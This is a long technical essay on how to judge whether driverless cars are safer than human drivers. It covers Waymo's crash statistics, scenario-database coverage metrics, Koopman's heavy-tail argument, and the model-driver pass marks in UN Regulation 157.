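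Crash counts from a single city can be too small to show whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that a typical driver in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while Waymo had none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 30% chance of no such crashes.

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study and the best from outside Waymo, counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets in four urban areas. The rate was 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice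 RAND's rate, partly because the study counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At this rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo would need no more than one to show an improvement at 95% confidence.

Teoh and colleagues also provide a check on Waymo's claims, using police records and about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Estimates for narrower categories of crash were much less certain. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the interval ran from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. That result now looks like chance, because Waymo's larger dataset has nine cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65.

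Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles. They therefore cannot support any claim about the freeways that California barred Waymo's cars from in November.

### What counts as a crash, and where

Until June 2025, federal rules made companies report almost any contact involving a driverless car. Human drivers report a much smaller share of their crashes. To make the two sets of reports comparable, Teoh and colleagues read accounts of 736 automated-vehicle crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

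The choice of which crashes to count can reverse the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes over 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, about 83% more than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million for human drivers. Counting only the 64 crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate. The second comparison is fairer, but it depends on how three researchers interpreted the companies' own reports.

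The human benchmark also varies with the area. For San Francisco, Waymo's estimate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate by a factor of about 1.47. In Phoenix, this adjustment explains the whole difference, since it raises Teoh and colleagues' rate from 1.33 to 1.96, and Waymo uses 1.95. In San Francisco, it raises their rate only to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive.

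Waymo's approach seems better suited to its own service, but it also produces a more favorable result. It gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with 76% from the IIHS figures. For all police-reportable crashes in the city, IIHS found a 35% reduction. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain this.

Empty cars complicate the comparison of injuries. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS study's police-reportable crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined several companies' driverless-car crashes that were serious enough to compare with human ones. Someone was injured in 28% of these, against 66% of the human crashes. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that airbag crashes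 fell about as much as injury crashes did. This is a good argument that empty cars account for only a small part of the 82% reduction.

Jang found that towing, though seemingly more objective, is also a misleading sign of a serious crash. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Companies tow an automated car that can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight.

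### Which human driver should a robotaxi beat?

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below this average does not make a fleet "safe", though they consider the average a legitimate and practical baseline.

A sober, attentive driver is a stricter standard. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If removing drunk drivers lowered the human death rate by the same share, to 0.64 per 100 million miles, the failure-free distance would rise from 275 million miles to about 466 million. This assumption is rough, since some of those crashes would have happened anyway.

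Nobody records how far sober and attentive people drive, so their true crash rate is unknown. Waymo therefore uses the sober, attentive driver as a standard mainly in its tests of collision avoidance, where it compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. A UN regulation on lane keeping also uses a model driver as its pass mark. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers might be the most natural comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo says no public data give those drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

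Another benchmark is drivers of newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than the general driving population, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's lead is so large that the choice of benchmark barely matters here, but it would matter a great deal for a company whose cars were only 10% better than average.

A regulator could also require a margin of improvement over human drivers. Waymo's record on injury crashes easily meets a requirement of half the human rate. It would not quite prove an 80% reduction, because the interval around its estimated 82% reduction begins at 79%. If the rule required a 70% reduction in every city, Waymo would fail in Los Angeles, where its reduction is 65%. Any benchmark based on human drivers also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles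 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved.

Betschinske and colleagues list several principles for acceptable risk that manufacturers can choose from under ISO 21448. Under a "positive risk balance", a system must prevent more harm than it causes. A second principle requires it to be at least as good as a comparable established system. A third bases the tolerable risk on the lowest natural death rate in the population, and a fourth requires the manufacturer to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Whether a car passes could therefore depend on which principle its manufacturer chooses.

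People who agree on the data still disagree about how safe driverless cars should be. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. Streetsblog USA, reporting on the same study, called the standard set by human drivers "way too low". Waymo cites later modelling by RAND, which found that releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. That is a strong argument against demanding perfection, provided that the cars really are better and keep improving after release, but it is a weaker excuse for a fault that the company could fix now.

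### How a good average can hide a dangerous situation

A fleet's crash rate is also an average, so handling a rare situation badly barely changes it. Suppose a car meets a certain kind of junction once every 10,000 miles and injures someone on one visit in 100, an appalling rate. This would add one injury crash per million miles. Waymo's actual rate is 0.67, so the total would be 1.67, still less than half the human benchmark of 3.77. A fleet with a lower average rate could have a worse failure of this kind and still beat the benchmark.

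Waymo's results vary by type of crash. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. In many of the front-to-rear crashes, a human driver presumably ran into the Waymo, since Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rarely rear-end anyone. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, too few to show a difference.

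Some failures don't appear in crash statistics. The cars that passed stopped school buses had caused no known collisions by the time of the first recall, so those violations didn't raise the crash rate. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match the way police databases count vehicles. If a Waymo stops suddenly and two vehicles behind it collide only with each other, the comparison doesn't count that crash.

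### Miles driven by older software

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. Most of those miles are fairly recent, because the company had driven only about 50 million by the end of 2024. But every formula above assumes a constant failure rate, and an update can change that rate, as the August 2025 release did around school buses.

The miles driven on a single release can be enough to show a large reduction in crashes with serious injuries, but not in fatal crashes. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a release in use for ten weeks covers about 40 million. Over that distance, human drivers would have roughly eight crashes with serious injuries but only about one fatal crash, so a release with no fatal crashes would be weak evidence of improvement.

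It is much harder to tell whether a release is worse than the one before. Suppose injury crashes rose by 20%, from 0.67 to 0.80 per million miles. The new software would still look excellent compared with human drivers. Over 40 million miles, it would have 32 crashes where the old software would have had 27, a difference that could easily be chance. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, reliably detecting the increase would take about 277 million miles, more than Waymo's total through June 2026.

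Miles driven on an earlier release still provide some evidence about the new one, because most of the software and hardware carries over. Engineers could count these miles at a reduced weight. At 25%, for example, 200 million old miles would add 50 million to the new release's own. The right weight depends on what the update changed, so crash statistics can't supply it.

Waymo instead decides whether a release is safe enough through a separate review with its own acceptance criteria, and treats the crash record as evidence that the review works. This argument is reasonable for general crash risk, because the record has stayed good over many reviewed releases. It is much weaker for particular situations, because the August 2025 release presumably passed the same review.

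### Getting by with fewer miles

A company can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before every release, so engineers look for substitutes, such as counting milder events, which occur more often, and inferring the rate of severe ones from them. This assumes a stable ratio between the two. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each one with a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include ten serious ones, but the actual number was three. The estimate was too high here, but it could as easily have been too low and concealed a danger.

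Simulation can concentrate on rare, dangerous situations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistically the simulated traffic behaves. They also cover only crashes that humans have had, and a driverless car may crash in other ways.

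Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing test driving without lowering confidence. They asked whether engineers could calculate the reduction, what might make the results invalid, which steps of the argument were missing, and whether the method worked without access to the system's internals. Every approach had missing steps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

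The baseline for the comparison is the ISO 21448 example of needless emergency braking, which rests on the strong assumptions that hazardous events are independent and that their expected number is proportional to the distance driven. Neither assumption holds when one software fault affects a whole fleet or when the test routes are easier than everyday driving. A manufacturer may add a safety factor to allow for doubts about the benchmark, but a factor of two doubles the required test distance.

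For more automated cars, the same calculation gives distances too long for anyone to drive. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft standard, ISO/TS 5083, on cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. The draft suggests "a similar amount" of test driving as for current driver-assistance systems, which a human supervises throughout. That amount seems based more on what companies can afford than on acceptable risk.

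Testing individual scenarios could save the most driving, since engineers can stage on a test track in an afternoon what a car might meet once in a million miles. But to turn the results into a failure rate per mile, they need to know how often each scenario occurs on the road and how much of the risk comes from scenarios they haven't listed.

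## How complete is a database of driving scenarios?

Scenario-based testing replaces most test driving with tests drawn from a catalogue of scenarios. Engineers collect the scenarios from recorded traffic and turn them into tests that run in simulation or on a track. This helps only if the catalogue contains the scenarios that matter, so engineers have looked for ways to measure how complete it is.

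### From recorded traffic to tests

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car from the next lane cuts in ahead". A logical scenario adds parameters and their ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of up to 10 m/s. A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example at 12 metres and 4 m/s, and is the only kind a simulator can run. A single logical scenario contains a practically unlimited number of concrete ones, so engineers usually measure coverage by counting types of scenario.

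*scenario.center* (Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, 2024) describes a database that extracts scenarios automatically. The software assigns every recorded road user to a lane, divides each drive into segments according to the road layout, and uses rules written by experts to detect events and interactions. The database stores what happened and the range and frequency of each parameter, so testers can replay a recording or generate new variants.

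Recorded traffic cannot react to the car under test. If that car brakes where the original driver did not, the recorded vehicle behind may hit it only because its motion is replayed. The database therefore also offers a replay mode in which a simulated driver takes over the other vehicle when such a conflict arises.

### What 100% meant on German motorways

In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024), De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp measured the coverage of scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. It contains more than 40,000 km of driving by over 100,000 cars and trucks. They treated each vehicle in turn as the "ego vehicle", the one from whose position they describe the scenario, and assumed that it could see everything within 100 metres.

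Their software searched for ten categories of scenario and found 237,497 examples. The most common category, following a vehicle that holds its speed, had 102,308 examples, and the rarest, merging into an occupied lane, had 819. Many events count twice because, when one car overtakes another, each car is the ego vehicle of its own scenario.

The first metric uses 18 tags, which describe the surrounding vehicles: car or truck, position, relative speed, and what they are doing. Combining 18 tags with ten categories gives 180 boxes. If *N* is the number of scenarios in a box and *n* the number required, then

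coverage = (sum of min(*n*, *N*) over all boxes) / (180 × *n*)

The formula counts at most *n* scenarios per box, so 100,000 ordinary scenarios cannot make up for an empty box elsewhere. With *n* = 10, coverage was 100%, because every tag appeared in at least ten scenarios of every category. With *n* = 100, nine boxes fell short, and coverage was 96.6%. The box with the fewest scenarios had 12. In these, the ego vehicle changes lanes ahead of another vehicle while someone nearby moves to the right.

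The 100% is therefore correct, but only for the 180 boxes that the researchers chose. None of the tags describes weather, lighting or road works. There is also no box for a pedestrian on the motorway, so the presence of one could not lower the score.

The other three metrics measure how much of the recorded traffic the ten categories describe. About 75% of the recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, either there were no other vehicles or none of them fitted a category. The researchers point out that adding a category called "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise this figure to 100% without any new driving data.

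The next metric is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario. It reached 100% only for vehicles in the ego vehicle's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead. With a limit of 15 metres, some vehicles were left out, particularly in traffic jams, where the second vehicle ahead is close but has no role in any scenario category. The last metric also measures whether a vehicle is part of a scenario for the whole time it is nearby, and its values were mostly somewhat lower.

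Improving one of these metrics can worsen another. Adding rare categories increases coverage of the recordings but creates boxes that are hard to fill. Errors can also inflate that coverage, as when software wrongly detects cut-ins everywhere.

These calculations leave out any event that the drones never recorded, unless someone has already thought of a tag for it. De Gelder and colleagues recognise this and distinguish coverage from completeness, which includes whether the driving data contain all relevant details of the operational design domain. They leave it to future research to measure completeness and to determine how much coverage is enough, so their metrics have no acceptance threshold.

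### When has the collector seen every type?

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule for when to stop collecting scenarios. The rule is based on the coupon collector's problem, which can be illustrated by working out how many football stickers someone must buy to get every player in an album. Each recorded scenario corresponds to a sticker and each scenario type to a player, except that some scenario types are much more common than others.

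Suppose that traffic consists of three types of scenario, which make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the total. The chance that *n* independent recordings all miss the rarest type is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. By then the chance of missing the 25% type is about 4 in 100 million. A collector therefore needs 59 recordings for a 95% chance of seeing all three types, and this number depends almost entirely on the frequency of the rarest type.

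Engineers do not know how many scenario types exist, unlike a sticker collector, who knows how many players there are. Hauer and colleagues therefore add an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability and simulate how many recordings it would take to see every type, including the imaginary one. If the engineers have more recordings than that and have found no new type, they can stop collecting.

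One of the invented datasets has 50,000 recordings and 45 types of motorway scenario. In the simulation, it takes 46,561 recordings to have 99% confidence of finding an undiscovered type that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, so the list is complete by this standard. For a type that makes up 1 in 100,000 scenarios, it takes 512,982 recordings, so more are needed.

The simulation is hardly necessary when the imaginary type is much rarer than the others. The answer is then the zero-failure bound again, with a new type in place of a failure: ln 0.01 / ln(1 − 0.0001) is about 46,050. (For the rarer type the formula gives about 460,500. The simulated 512,982 is 11% higher, although the simulation agrees with the formula for two of the other datasets.)

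The rule therefore has the same weaknesses as the zero-failure bound. It assumes independent samples, but neighbouring vehicles in one traffic jam are not independent. The recordings must also come from the kind of roads where the car will drive. Hauer and colleagues note that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal mountain scenarios.

Someone must also choose how rare a missing scenario type may be, and even a type that makes up 1 in 100,000 scenarios is not very rare. The highD recordings contain about six scenarios per kilometre. At that rate, such a type would occur about once every 17,000 km, and a fleet that drives as far as Waymo's would encounter it several hundred times a week.

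Measured completeness also depends on how finely engineers divide traffic into types. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to sort highD scenarios into 64, 128 or 256 categories. Scenarios within the finer categories were more alike, but more of those categories were rare, so a complete collection needed more data. A company could therefore reach completeness sooner by using coarser categories.

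### Estimating the unseen share

The coupon-collector rule looks for one missing type, but there may be thousands. If 10,000 undiscovered types each make up 1 in 100,000 scenarios, together they account for 10% of traffic. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the total share of unseen types. If *n* is the number of recordings and *f*<sub>1</sub> the number of types that occur exactly once among them, then

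unseen share ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*

Removing one recording from the collection removes its type only if no other recording has that type. If we test each of the *n* recordings this way, the type disappears *f*<sub>1</sub> times, once for each type recorded only once. The fraction *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* is a good estimate of the chance that the next recording will be of a new type. If 10,000 recordings include 50 types seen only once, about 0.5% of new scenarios should belong to types that are not yet in the collection.

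In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on enormous numbers of generated inputs. He compared the tester to an ecologist who has caught some of the insect species in a rainforest and wants to know how many remain. Each distinct behaviour of the program counts as a species. If no input has yet caused an error, the chance that the next one will is at most the chance that it produces any new behaviour. In trials totalling 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the estimates had reasonably low bias. The bound applies only to inputs from the same fuzzer, just as an estimate for driving applies only to traffic like that recorded.

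The answer also depends on what counts as a type. All ten highD categories occur hundreds of times, so *f*<sub>1</sub> is zero and so is the estimated unseen share. Finer categories can make data look much less complete. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) took activities recorded by wearable motion sensors and divided them ever more finely, by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement. With the finest division, about 95% of expected use fell into states with fewer than five examples.

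Ideally, two driving situations would count as different types whenever the car might handle them differently. Engineers cannot know in advance which situations those are, so an unseen share of 0.5% means little without the definition of the types used to calculate it.

### Surprises that may never run out

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that rare events may be too varied for anyone to collect. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), he imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Engineers drive it for a billion miles and fix every problem they find. The outcome depends on how many kinds of surprise there are:

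| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during testing | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | Much longer, if the fixes work | 1.01 million miles |
| Good–Turing estimate: share of further surprises that would be new | Almost 0% | About 99% |

Both cars have the same failure rate before the fixes. For the car that faces 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and fixes improves that rate by just 1%. This is known as the heavy-tail problem. Each kind of surprise is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they make up much of the risk.

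The last row, which is not part of Koopman's example, suggests that a company could use its own incident records to tell which column applies to it. If surprises are still usually of a new kind after the first thousand, the tail is heavy, but if most are repeats, fixing them should help a lot.

Koopman's more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives reasons to expect a heavy tail. The world keeps changing, and ordinary things keep combining in new ways. A pedestrian may rest a hand on the pole of a permanent stop sign, or a road worker may hold a stop sign on a pole. The car should stop in both cases, but if a worker is holding the sign, it must stay stopped until the sign changes to "slow". Koopman thinks catching enough such cases for acceptable safety is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all, and that driverless taxis will need remote assistants for a long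 time.

This would be a serious problem for ISO 21448. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), a heavy tail could make it too expensive to find enough of these scenarios to be confident that the car is safe. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) says the standard does not specify how many hazardous scenarios may remain or how often they may occur.

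The argument is plausible but hard to disprove, because Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data and says that any mistake without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. A new situation also need not be dangerous, since a car that slows down for whatever it does not recognise may handle many of them. Waymo's low injury rate suggests that its cars cope with most surprises on city streets, although its repeated recalls suggest that they still meet new ones.

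### Familiar things in new combinations

Combinatorial testing, which covers small groups of values instead of every complete combination, is the usual way to test familiar things in new combinations. For the ten factors with five values each in the braking example, the number of tests grows quickly with the size of the group:

| What the tests must include | Combinations | Minimum number of tests |
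|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | 25 |
| Every triple | 15,000 | 125 |
| Every group of four | 131,250 | 625 |
| Every complete combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

The minimum number of tests is five raised to the power of the number of factors in the group, or 125 for groups of three, and real test suites usually need more. Covering all triples still takes hundreds of tests instead of millions, which is an excellent tradeoff if failures depend on no more than three factors.

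If a failure requires four particular values, a random test has a 1 in 625 chance of containing them, and a pairwise suite of 50 tests has only about an 8% chance. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) reports that engineers mostly measure coverage one factor at a time, or for interactions of two or three factors at most.

Combinatorial testing also does not account for how often each combination occurs, so the share of tests passed does not estimate the failure rate on the road. It leaves out timing and the order of events unless testers include them as factors. It can also miss how the elements of a scene relate to each other. In Koopman's example, a list that records only "person, pole, stop sign" describes both the pedestrian and the road worker, so a test suite could cover that triple without ever including the worker.

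Mühlenstädt and Bause therefore represent traffic as a graph, where each point is a road user and the lines show who is following, beside or opposite whom. They defined 18 patterns and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes from six American cities and 2,050 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. Overall, the patterns covered 62% of the points in the graphs.

The vehicle ahead moved out of the lane at an intersection in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. That is about six simulated scenes, compared with the 168 expected at the real-world rate. Simple following was more common in the simulator, at 42.3% compared with 31.8% in real traffic. Counting the simulated scenes would not have revealed these differences.

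Comparing a test suite with real traffic is more informative than checking it against a list alone. But the recording of real traffic is also limited, and the patterns mostly describe single moments, not how events unfold. The graph also doesn't record who is holding a stop sign, although engineers could add such relationships.

### SUNRISE and ISO 34505

The EU-funded SUNRISE project has built a framework for assessing automated vehicles, from the creation of scenarios to monitoring after release. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, review the measurements it could use and group them into six types:

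- coverage: how much of the operational design domain the scenarios address
- completeness: whether each description contains the necessary information
- criticality: how dangerous the situation is
- diversity: how much the scenarios differ
- exposure: how often a scenario occurs
- complexity: how difficult it is for a driver or an automated system

Completeness has a narrower meaning for a scenario description than for a database, and it depends on the system under test. A description can leave out the colour of the car ahead if the system does not respond to colour, but it needs to include the colour if the system uses cameras and colour might affect what it detects.

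There are many ways to measure coverage, including the share of a neural network's internal units that the tests activate. Some measures cannot be expressed as a percentage, and others can never reach 100%. A low score may also be harmless if the missing scenarios don't occur in practice, such as rain inside a tunnel. In the SUNRISE framework, coverage supports the safety argument, but the final decision to pass or fail a vehicle does not directly use any scenario metric.

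The international standard ISO 34505:2025 deals with evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases. It applies to vehicles that can drive themselves under at least some conditions, including those that may ask a human to take over. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, includes criteria such as a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity, and coverage of the requirements and the operational domain. The scope gives no minimum coverage.

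### Does higher coverage find more failures?

None of this work has shown that it does for driving scenarios. The highD experiment measured only how well categories described recorded traffic and did not test any automated car. Mühlenstädt and Bause compared two collections of scenes, but not the failures that each would reveal. The SUNRISE review lists the validation of metrics as needing more research.

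There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Hauer and colleagues point out that dividing scenarios into types and testing each one cannot, in general, be shown to find more failures than choosing tests at random. Suppose that a common type makes up 90% of traffic and a rare type 10%, and that testers can afford ten tests. They can either draw scenarios at random from traffic or run five of each type:

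| Failure rates | Chance of finding a failure with random tests | With five tests of each type |
|---|---|---|
| Common type 1%, rare type 20% | 25% | 69% |
| Common type 3%, rare type 0% | 24% | 14% |

Spreading tests evenly across scenario types helps a great deal when the failures are concentrated in the rare type, but it makes matters worse when they are all in the common one. Hauer and colleagues therefore recommend organising the tests by scenario type and then, within each type, choosing extreme cases, where engineers have reason to expect failures.

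A database can also overstate what a test covers. Hauer and colleagues describe a test in which a car should move into a gap between two others. One version of the software changes lanes and gets too close. Another keeps a larger safety distance and never changes lanes. The database would list this as a lane-change test for both versions, but the test doesn't show that the second can change lanes safely. Testers should therefore measure coverage by what the car did during the test.

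Researchers could test whether coverage is useful by running several test suites on software releases with known faults, such as those that led to Waymo's recalls. The suites would need the same number of tests but different levels of coverage, because a larger suite might find more faults simply by containing more tests.

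## The UN lane-keeping regulation: a model driver as the pass mark

A regulator has to approve or reject a car long before anyone has a complete catalogue of driving scenarios. UN Regulation No. 157, the first international regulation for cars that drive themselves, identifies three kinds of dangerous situation and defines numerically which collisions the car must avoid in them. Much of the definition is based on a simulated human driver, and requires the car to prevent any collision that this driver could have prevented.

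The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while the driver stays available to take over. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which in practice restricted the systems to traffic jams. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows 130 km/h and lane changes. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation.

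The system must not cause any collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Its risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". An engineer could not tell from these phrases alone whether a particular crash on a test track is a failure, so the regulation adds figures.

### Three scenarios, and what they leave out

| Scenario | What happens | When the car must avoid a collision |
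|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | A slower vehicle moves over from the next lane | When the gap is larger than a formula allows |
| Cut-out | The vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle | In every case simulated for speeds up to 60 km/h |
| Deceleration | The vehicle ahead brakes suddenly | Even under full braking, unless that vehicle has just cut in too closely |

In all three, the danger comes from ahead and the simulated driver can only brake, not steer. The cut-in formula also assumes that the other vehicle holds its speed, although drivers who cut in often brake right afterwards.

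The track tests are broader and include stationary motorcycles and pedestrians, partly blocked lanes, and vehicles that speed up or slow down while cutting in. The approval authority picks the speeds and distances. It doesn't have to assess other situations unless it considers this justified. These include faded lane markings, wrong-way drivers, emergency vehicles, people directing traffic, and pedestrians crossing when the car is travelling faster than 60 km/h.

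Some of these resemble the situations behind Waymo's recalls, but they are less alarming here because a lane-keeping car has a driver. The car should ask the driver to take over for events such as road works and approaching emergency vehicles, though it must first recognise the road works. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop.

### One cut-in, worked through

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s) and a car doing 72 km/h (20 m/s) moves into its lane. The speed difference, *v*, is 10 m/s. The time to collision, or TTC, is the gap between the cars divided by *v*. The automated car must avoid a collision if, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking,

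TTC > *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

For *v* = 10 m/s, the right-hand side is 0.83 + 0.35, or 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of 11.8 metres. The car closes 3.5 metres of that gap in the 0.35 seconds before it brakes, and another 8.3 metres while braking at 6 m/s² to match the other car's speed. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

This clause treats a collision as a failure if the gap is 12 metres, but does not require the car to avoid one if the gap is 11 metres. At 11 metres, a car that braked exactly as the formula assumes would hit the other car at about 11 km/h. The car must still try to reduce the harm, and a more general clause requires it to avoid any collision it safely can.

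An annex offers two driver models as guidance on which collisions are preventable. The "competent and careful" driver has these parameters:

| Step in a cut-in | Value |
|---|---|
| Sideways movement that counts as normal | Up to 0.375 m from the middle of the lane |
| Time to perceive the risk | 0.4 s |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 s |
| Time to reach full braking | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |
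| Longest TTC at which the driver brakes | 2 s |

In the same cut-in, this driver closes 11.5 metres of the gap before braking, 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and 3.9 metres under full braking. The gap must therefore be at least 21 metres when the other car leaves its normal zone. How much of it remains when the tyre is 0.3 metres over the marking depends on how fast the other car moves sideways. For a car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide, the smallest safe gaps at that moment are:

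| Sideways speed | Cut-in formula | Careful driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s | 11.8 m | 9.9 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 11.8 m | 13.2 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 11.8 m | 15.8 m |

The regulation therefore contains two pass marks for the same event. With a gap of 11 metres and a slow cut-in, the model driver avoids a collision that would be allowed under the formula. With a gap of 15 metres and a fast cut-in, the model driver crashes, even though the formula requires the car to avoid the collision. The formula is binding and the driver model is only guidance, but approval authorities may also use the model to decide how difficult a test is.

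The second model in the annex, the Fuzzy Safety Model, represents a driver who anticipates trouble and slows down gently. It checks whether the other vehicle is on a course that could lead to a collision, then brakes in proportion to the danger. At the speeds in this example, it starts to brake gently at any gap below about 110 metres. At that distance, if the cars are 1.6 metres apart sideways, the model brakes when the other vehicle drifts towards the model's lane at as little as 0.13 m/s.

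### Where the numbers came from

Meeting records collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rules, show that Germany's expert presented the reasons for the cut-in requirement. In February 2020, four months before the regulation was adopted, the terms of the formula were still unsettled. The 0.35 seconds is the time an automated car needs to perceive the danger and build up its braking. Korea's expert later noted that the regulation took its reference values for braking strength from the UN's braking rules for cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These values describe what brakes can be expected to do, and nobody seems to have derived them from a tolerable number of crashes.

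Japanese experts supplied the careful-driver model. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, point out that the regulation gives no source or reason for the model's parameter values, such as its 0.75-second delay. Some of the background is in a document from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members build cars that would have to meet the pass mark. That doesn't make the values wrong, and the developers based them on extensive observations of drivers.

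Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the Fuzzy Safety Model, tested it against the existing pass marks, and successfully proposed it for the amended regulation.

### Four models and 99 cut-ins

*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) describes that test, which compared the cut-in formula, the careful driver, the team's own fuzzy model and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye. The test used highD, the drone recordings of German motorways also used to measure scenario coverage.

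The researchers found 99 cut-ins in which the time to collision (TTC) fell to 5 seconds or less. The human drivers had avoided a collision every time. The researchers then simulated each model in the human driver's place. If the simulated car crashed, the model had wrongly classed a preventable collision as unpreventable.

A model that braked for everything might well avoid all 99 collisions, so the researchers also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in their own adjacent lanes, for which any braking was unnecessary.

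| Model | Cut-ins classed as preventable, out of 99 | Needless braking, out of 243,897 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | 85 | 0 |
| Careful driver | 90 | 3 |
| RSS | 99 | 786 (0.3%) |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 99 | 15,782 (6.5%) |

Under the formula, a car could have crashed in 14 situations where ordinary motorists avoided a crash. In every case that the formula or the careful-driver model got wrong, the real driver braked no harder than 3 m/s², half the deceleration the formula assumes. The real drivers had seen the cut-in coming and slowed early, whereas the formula and the careful-driver model include only emergency reactions.

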